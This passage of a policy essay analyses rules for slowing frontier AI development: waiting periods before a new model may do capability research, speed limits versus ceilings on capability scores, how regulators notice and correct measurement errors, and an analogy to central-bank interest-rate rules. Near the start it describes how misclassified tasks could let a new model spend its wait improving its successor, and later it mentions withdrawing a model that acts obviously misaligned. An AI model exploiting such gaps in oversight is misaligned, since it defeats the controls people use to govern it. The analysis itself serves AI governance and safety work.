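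Suppose a new model carries out 100,000 tasks during its wait, of which 10,000 are capability research, and auditors classify 95 per cent of each kind correctly. They miss 500 capability tasks and wrongly flag 4,500 permitted ones, about a third of all the tasks they flag. The missed tasks may do little harm, because the developer still loses 95 per cent of the forbidden help. Misclassifying a whole category is more serious. If auditors treat all data filtering as safety work because some of it removes dangerous material, the new model can spend the entire wait improving its successor's training data.

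For now, Anthropic draws this line itself. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who could judge it but doesn't say that anyone will check the 14-day wait or log which jobs use the new model.

### When each model brings a larger gain

Even with perfect dates and classifications, a wait controls only part of the pace of development. If $G$ is the capability gained per model, $D$ the time needed to develop it and $W$ the wait, then

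$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{gain per model}}{\text{time between models}} = \frac{G}{D + W}.$$

This calculation makes the assumption most favorable to the wait, that all research stops until it ends. Suppose a developer takes three months to build each model and gains 3.5 ECI points each time. Without a wait, that is 14 points a year, the frontier's recent pace. The table shows what happens if the gain per model then doubles.

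| Wait | Points a year at 3.5 per model | Points a year at 7 per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 28 |
| Half a month | 12 | 24 |
| 2 months | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 3 months | 7 | 14 |
| 9 months | 3.5 | 7 |

A three-month wait at first halves the developer's pace, from 14 points a year to 7. Once the gain per model doubles, the pace returns to 14 points a year without the developer breaking the rule. A score-based limit of 7 points a year would have forbidden this.

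The regulator could respond with a longer wait. To hold the pace at a chosen value $v$, it would need

$$W = \frac{G}{v} - D.$$

Holding the pace at 7 points a year with the doubled gain requires a wait of nine months instead of three. To calculate that wait, the regulator has to measure $G$, the difference between two capability scores. If each score has an independent random error of 1 point, the error in $G$ has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the resulting error in the wait is $1.4/7$ of a year, or about two and a half months. That is as long as the wait Amodei proposes. A regulator can set a wait without measuring capability, but using it to hold a particular pace brings back the errors of a score-based rate limit.

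A wait may even encourage larger gains, because the developer has to wait only once per model. Suppose the developer can spend six months on a model instead of three and gain 7 points instead of 3.5. Without a wait, both schedules give 14 points a year. With a two-month wait, the longer schedule gives 10.5 and the shorter one 8.4. A developer that chose the longer schedule would produce fewer models with bigger jumps between them, which is a problem for a rule intended to prevent sudden change.

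### How much time the waits would buy

Research continues during a wait, because the developer can keep using its previous model. Häggström assumes in Anthropic's favour that research stops, and still finds the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models come before humans lose control, the rule would delay that loss by only 84 days.

Estimated delays are shorter in models that let research continue. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. They explain that the delay is this short because the best AI model already cleared for research is only slightly behind the newest.

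Lifland used the same group's model to study earlier milestones. He assumed that a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. With a 14-day wait, the median delays were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These results come from wide distributions. Their rough agreement with Gould and Bostock is weak support because both analyses rely on the same model.

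The model gives an even smaller effect for Anthropic's other announced delay, which postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's median estimate is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is smaller because other research continues while one training run is delayed, whereas a 14-day wait on every model slows the feedback from each model to the next.

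How much a developer loses by using an older model depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose a model's usefulness for research is measured by how much research it can do in a day, and all research depends on it. When a wait comes into force, the developer has to go back to an older model and keeps this share of its research speed:

| Required age of the model | If usefulness doubles every year | If usefulness doubles every 3 months |
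|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 97% | 89% |
| 2 months | 89% | 63% |
| 9 months | 59% | 13% |

The loss later shrinks, because slower research also narrows the gap between old and new models. But the wait sets the developer back most when progress is fastest, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. A nine-month-old frontier model is 10.5 ECI points behind the newest if progress is 14 points a year, and 21 points behind if progress is 28 points a year. The AI Futures Project counts this as a major advantage, because it considers faster progress riskier. It adds that people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research might accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

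This partly answers the objection about larger gains. A wait slows the cause of the growth in gains if AI systems are doing more of the research, but not if developers have more chips or better human ideas. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, according to Mowshowitz, and Tech Trenches puts the share at around 80 per cent. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the estimated 1.9-fold speed-up, removing its contribution would reduce the pace to about 1.2 times its earlier level. A wait would reduce the pace by less, because older models would still contribute.

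A wait also gives people time to study each new model before it influences the next. During the wait, the strongest model can work on safety but not on capabilities, so safety research gets a head start. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. However, the wait doesn't get longer when there is more to study, so a 60-day wait allows about 17 days of study per point if a model gains 3.5 points, but only about 9 if it gains 7.

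Gould and Bostock cite Amodei's September argument that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. If that ratio also held for longer waits, a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months. The ratio is 2.6 for a 14-day wait, so it may keep falling as the wait gets longer, in which case a one-year delay would need an even longer wait. Lifland welcomes the proposed 60 to 90 days as a first step but recommends a longer period. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine a lag with a cap on compute for capability research, because the cap slows development immediately while the lag has more of its effect later.

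## How mistakes are noticed and corrected

Longer waits and better tests reduce the errors in a limit, but some mistakes will remain. A rule fails gracefully if those mistakes stay small and someone can correct them in time. This depends mostly on how large the breach becomes, how soon someone notices it, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the error makes the rule too loose or too strict.

### One error under both limits

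Suppose the best model has a true ECI of 173, but the tests register only two thirds of any further gain, perhaps because new models improve most at things the benchmarks don't cover. Suppose also that a dangerous capability appears at a true ECI of 190, and that the regulator, who doesn't know this number, guesses cautiously and sets a ceiling of 185. A model can then reach a true 191 before its score reaches 185, so a developer can legally pass the dangerous level. If the developer goes from 173 to 191 in one step, the first sign of the mistake is the dangerous model itself. However, a model's true ECI can exceed the ceiling by at most 6 points, because the ceiling still blocks any model that scores above 185.

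Suppose the regulator instead permits an increase of 3.5 points every six months. The true steps are 5.25 points, so the developer's next four models are at about 178, 183.5, 189 and 194. The fourth passes the dangerous level after two years, six months earlier than the regulator intended. By then the developer is 7 points above the intended path, and the gap keeps growing by 3.5 points a year. But the regulator has had three weaker models to study before the fourth.

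Studying the new models helps only if it brings in evidence from outside the faulty tests. Suppose assessors also use a second set of tasks that measures the full gain, and that both scores have independent random errors of 1 point. The second set's score would then be higher by an average of 1.75 points for the first new model and 3.5 for the second. Random error alone would put it more than 2.3 points higher only 5 per cent of the time. If the regulator treats a gap above 2.3 points as a sign of a mistake, it has about an 80 per cent chance of noticing the mistake at the second model.

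Developers under a ceiling would probably release intermediate models too, and the regulator could make the same comparison. But only the speed limit guarantees those models, since a developer under a ceiling could choose to skip them. Neither rule helps much if the dangerous capability appears abruptly, with no weaker version in the previous model.

If the tests exaggerate gains by half instead, the ceiling stops developers at a true 181 and the speed limit allows only 4.7 points a year. This delays development, but the regulator can end the delay by changing a number. Developers also have a strong reason to find such mistakes, which lose them money. Even an honest company has much less reason to look for a mistake in its favour. If errors of 3 points are equally common in both directions, and the regulator corrects all the strict ones but only half of the loose ones, the limits will be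 too loose by an average of 0.75 points. Regulators should therefore retest on a timetable instead of waiting for complaints.

Errors that make a limit too loose are also harder to undo. Barnett considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the largest open models' files total about a terabyte. A government that deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to another. Barnett recommends a conservative approach because people may not recognise the point of no return in advance.

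### The rising cost of late discovery

How soon a mistake shows matters more if progress is speeding up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability $F$ runs from 0 to 1 over this period and grows according to

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta \times 10^{F} \times \sqrt{xK},$$

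where $K$ is the developer's installed compute, $x$ the share it spends on capability research and $\theta$ a constant. The factor $10^F$ makes research ten times as productive at the end of the period as at the start, because the models themselves help with it. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles the square root every year. At full speed the whole period takes 18 months, but the first half of the capability range takes about 15 of them and the second half only about 3. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, partly taken from the AI Futures Project, and not as estimates.

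The formula gives the effect of a delay. For example, a developer might continue at full speed past a limit where it should have stopped, and the regulator might take two months to notice.

| Start of the two-month delay | Share of the capability range gained before anyone notices |
|---|---|
| Beginning of the period | 3% |
| Month 6 | 5% |
| Month 12 | 12% |
| Month 16 | 40% |

The same delay matters about 15 times as much at the end as at the beginning. Gan also puts three quarters of the period's total risk in the second half of the capability range, where an average month carries about 15 times the risk of an average month in the first half.

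A ceiling is especially vulnerable to delays in noticing mistakes, because developers below it can move at full speed. In Gan's model, they would reach a ceiling a quarter of the way up the range after 11 months, and if it failed to stop them, a one-month delay in noticing would add 4 per cent of the range. They would reach a ceiling three quarters of the way up after 17 months, and the same delay would take them to the end. A speed limit on measured capability holds the pace down throughout, so a given percentage error in it has about the same effect late in the period as early. A limit on the growth of physical compute doesn't have this advantage, because faster gains in efficiency would still speed up capability growth.

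A fixed testing timetable also becomes inadequate. If a regulator wanted to test after every 5 per cent of the capability range, it would have three and a half months before the first test, but only five days between the tests at 90 and 95 per cent. If a working speed limit spread the range evenly over five years, testers would always have three months between tests.

A pause creates a related problem because chips accumulate while developers wait. In Gan's scenario, a rival country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it secretly broke a joint pause at the start. It would need 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Detecting a breach within a year would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Gan is concerned with deliberate cheating, but the idle chips would also make an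 accidental overshoot faster.

### Accept, wait or withdraw

Once a regulator discovers that a developer has exceeded the limit, it has to decide what to do about the model. Suppose a speed limit of 7 points a year started at an ECI of 173. After one year the developer's best model should be at 180 or below, but the regulator finds a mistake in its tests and concludes that the model is really at 184.

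It could accept 184 as the new base, make the developer wait until the permitted path reaches 184, or withdraw the model and send the developer back to 180. The table assumes steady growth at the permitted rate whenever the developer is allowed to grow. The last column adds up the excess over the intended path, counting 1 point of excess for one year as one point-year.

| Response | Level at discovery | One year later | Two years later | Excess over those two years |
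|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the new base | 184 | 191 | 198 | 8 point-years |
| Wait | 184 | 187 | 194 | 1.1 point-years |
| Withdraw the model | 180 | 187 | 194 | 0 |

Accepting the new base is simple and disrupts nobody, but the developer permanently keeps the 4 extra points. This rewards companies for not investigating mistakes in their favour. If each yearly comparison has a random error of 1.4 points, and companies get every strict error corrected but keep every loose one, capability rises by an extra 0.56 points a year on average. After ten years the frontier is 5.6 points too high, nearly ten months of permitted growth, even though the measurements are unbiased.

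The wait lasts about seven months and returns the developer to the intended path, which has the same effect as counting from a fixed starting point. The developer has the stronger model early but gains nothing permanent, and it can report a mistake without losing a product. The regulator's new estimate may also be wrong, but an error of 1.4 points changes the wait by only about two and a half months.

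Withdrawal removes the excess at once if the developer has a model at 180 to fall back on. It can't undo research the developer has already done with the stronger model. It also punishes the developer for an error that may have been the regulator's. To guard against this, a developer would need the same 2.3-point margin for random error as a regulator with yearly checks, and would give up a third of its yearly allowance. Developers would have good reason to keep quiet about mistakes they found themselves.

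Waiting looks best for most overshoots, and withdrawal makes sense when the model itself is dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a company's model does something obviously misaligned, slowing down is not enough, and the company should take the model out of use until good safeguards are in place. It suggests putting a named person in charge of that decision. Companies might also need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected.

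Under a permanent ceiling, a regulator can't correct a breach by waiting for the limit to catch up, because the limit never rises. If it finds a model at 191 under a ceiling meant to hold at 185, it has to raise the ceiling or withdraw the model. If it raised the ceiling after every breach, the ceiling would no longer limit capability. A regulator can wait if the ceiling has a condition for lifting it, as Pachocki's does, but nobody can say how long developers would take to meet the condition.

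### Interest rates without a known level

Central banks have faced a version of the choice between levels and changes for decades. A common way to set interest rates relies on two natural rates that nobody can observe. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation stays stable, and the natural rate of interest is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that keeps unemployment at its natural rate. Around 1970, American policymakers thought the natural rate of unemployment was about 4 per cent, but later estimates put it at nearly 6 per cent.

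Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, simulated how much such mistakes matter. They built a small model of the American economy from data for 1969 to 2002 and compared rules for setting the interest rate. One rule is the best available if the central bank knows the natural rates. If the bank underestimates natural unemployment by 1 point, this rule directly lowers the interest rate by 1.8 points. The alternative, a difference rule, uses neither natural rate:

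$$f_t = f_{t-1} + 0.35\,(\pi_t - \pi^*) - 5.96\,(u_t - u_{t-1}),$$

where $f$ is the interest rate, $\pi$ inflation, $\pi^*$ the inflation target and $u$ unemployment. If unemployment is steady and inflation is 2 points above target, the bank raises the interest rate by 0.7 points every quarter until inflation falls.

Orphanides and Williams scored each rule by a loss, where lower is better, that combines the variances of inflation around its target, of unemployment around its true natural rate and of changes in the interest rate. They varied the errors in the estimated natural rates from zero to three times a baseline, the typical error of a bank that has the right statistical model but only the data available at the time. They also tried a mixed rule that responds mainly to changes but gives a little weight to the estimated natural rates.

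| Errors in the natural rates | Rule that relies on natural rates | Difference rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Baseline | 4.71 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Twice the baseline | 15.16 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Three times the baseline | 32.58 | 1.46 | 1.71 |

If the bank knows the natural rates, the difference rule, which ignores them, raises the loss by 19 per cent. With baseline errors, relying on the natural rates produces more than three times the loss of the difference rule. The result depends on how people form expectations. In a second model, in which expectations matter even more, the difference rule raises the loss by 13 per cent when the natural rates are known. In a third, in which people base their expectations mostly on the past, it more than doubles the loss, from 2.19 to 5.13, and does better only if the errors are about three times the baseline.

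Orphanides and Williams also simulated a mistake like that of the 1970s, in which both natural rates rise by 1.5 points over two and a half years and the bank learns of it slowly. Under the rule that relies on natural rates, inflation peaks nearly 7 points higher than it otherwise would have, and is still almost 3 points too high after seven years. Under the difference rule, inflation still rises at first but comes back down much sooner.

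This is encouraging for rules based on change, but the difference rule still contains a level, the inflation target. The bank observes inflation every quarter, and the rule keeps adjusting the interest rate until inflation returns to the target. A speed limit on AI has no equivalent target to correct it. If 7 points a year is too fast for safety research to keep up, nobody can see this in a published figure, and the rule permits another 7 points the next year. Central banks can also reverse a mistake by moving the interest rate back, whereas a developer can't easily reverse a gain in capability. The loss in these simulations averages over many moderate misses, which is the wrong way to score a rule that is supposed to prevent a single catastrophe.

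Janet Yellen, who had sat on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, raised a related objection in her published comments on the paper. She recalled that in 1994 and 1995 the committee was inclined to keep raising rates until it saw signs of a slowdown, although rate rises take a long time to work. She feared that it would raise them too far, and valued a rule based on levels because it suggested that a rate of about 6 per cent was roughly right. A speed limit on AI similarly gives no indication of when to stop.

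### Adding checkpoints to a speed limit

The mixed rule does slightly better than the difference rule unless errors are large, which suggests that a speed limit might also work better if it considered capability levels. A regulator could add fixed checkpoints where developers must stop until assessors have examined the model.

In the earlier example, the tests register only two thirds of each gain. With a speed limit of 7 points a year and a checkpoint at a score of 180, the developer reaches the checkpoint after one year with a model whose true level is 183.5. If assessors try the model on real work and find that it is 3.5 points stronger than its score, the regulator can correct the scale and make the developer wait six months, while the dangerous level is still 6.5 points away. With only the ceiling of 185, assessors might not have examined a model this way until the developer had built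 one with a true level of 191.

A checkpoint can be wrong in the same ways as a ceiling, but the speed limit makes the error less serious. An offset of 3 points moves the checkpoint by about five months of permitted growth, and the developer crosses it in a small increment rather than a large jump. Checkpoints can also stop errors from building up over the years if assessors use something independent of the index, such as a fixed set of tasks reserved for this purpose. If they only rerun the usual benchmarks, they will repeat the original mistake.

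The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, AI may already have passed more dangerous ones. A checkpoint should therefore stop developers automatically when a score reaches it, and they should need approval to continue. If a random error of 1 point triggers the checkpoint early, the developer loses up to about two months of permitted growth. This error makes the limit too strict, but it is easy to undo.

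The group's own plan to adjust compute shares by measured capability is closer to how central banks work. If progress is faster than intended, for whatever reason, the government can see this in the next measurement and tighten the shares. It can also reverse an adjustment that turns out to be wrong. The group would also introduce the minimum share for published safety research at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25 per cent once the system works.

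A government may run out of compute to take away. With 70 per cent reserved for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, 5 per cent is left for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would, for an effective total of 10 per cent. Suppose the readings show progress of 14 points a year when the government wanted 7. Because of the square root in Gan's formula, halving the pace means cutting that total to a quarter, or 2.5 per cent. Banning the remaining capability research would leave 5 per cent and a pace of about 10 points a year, so the government would also have to halve the safety research to reach 7. If total compute keeps doubling every six months, the research share has to fall to a quarter again the next year to hold that pace, even without any help from better models.

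The group acknowledges that a constant share also puts most of the delay at low levels of capability, although extra time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and stronger models can help with safety research. Tightening the shares as measured capability rises would move some of the delay to higher levels of capability. At the strictest setting, companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers. The group treats this as essentially a pause, and auditors could enforce it without measuring capability.
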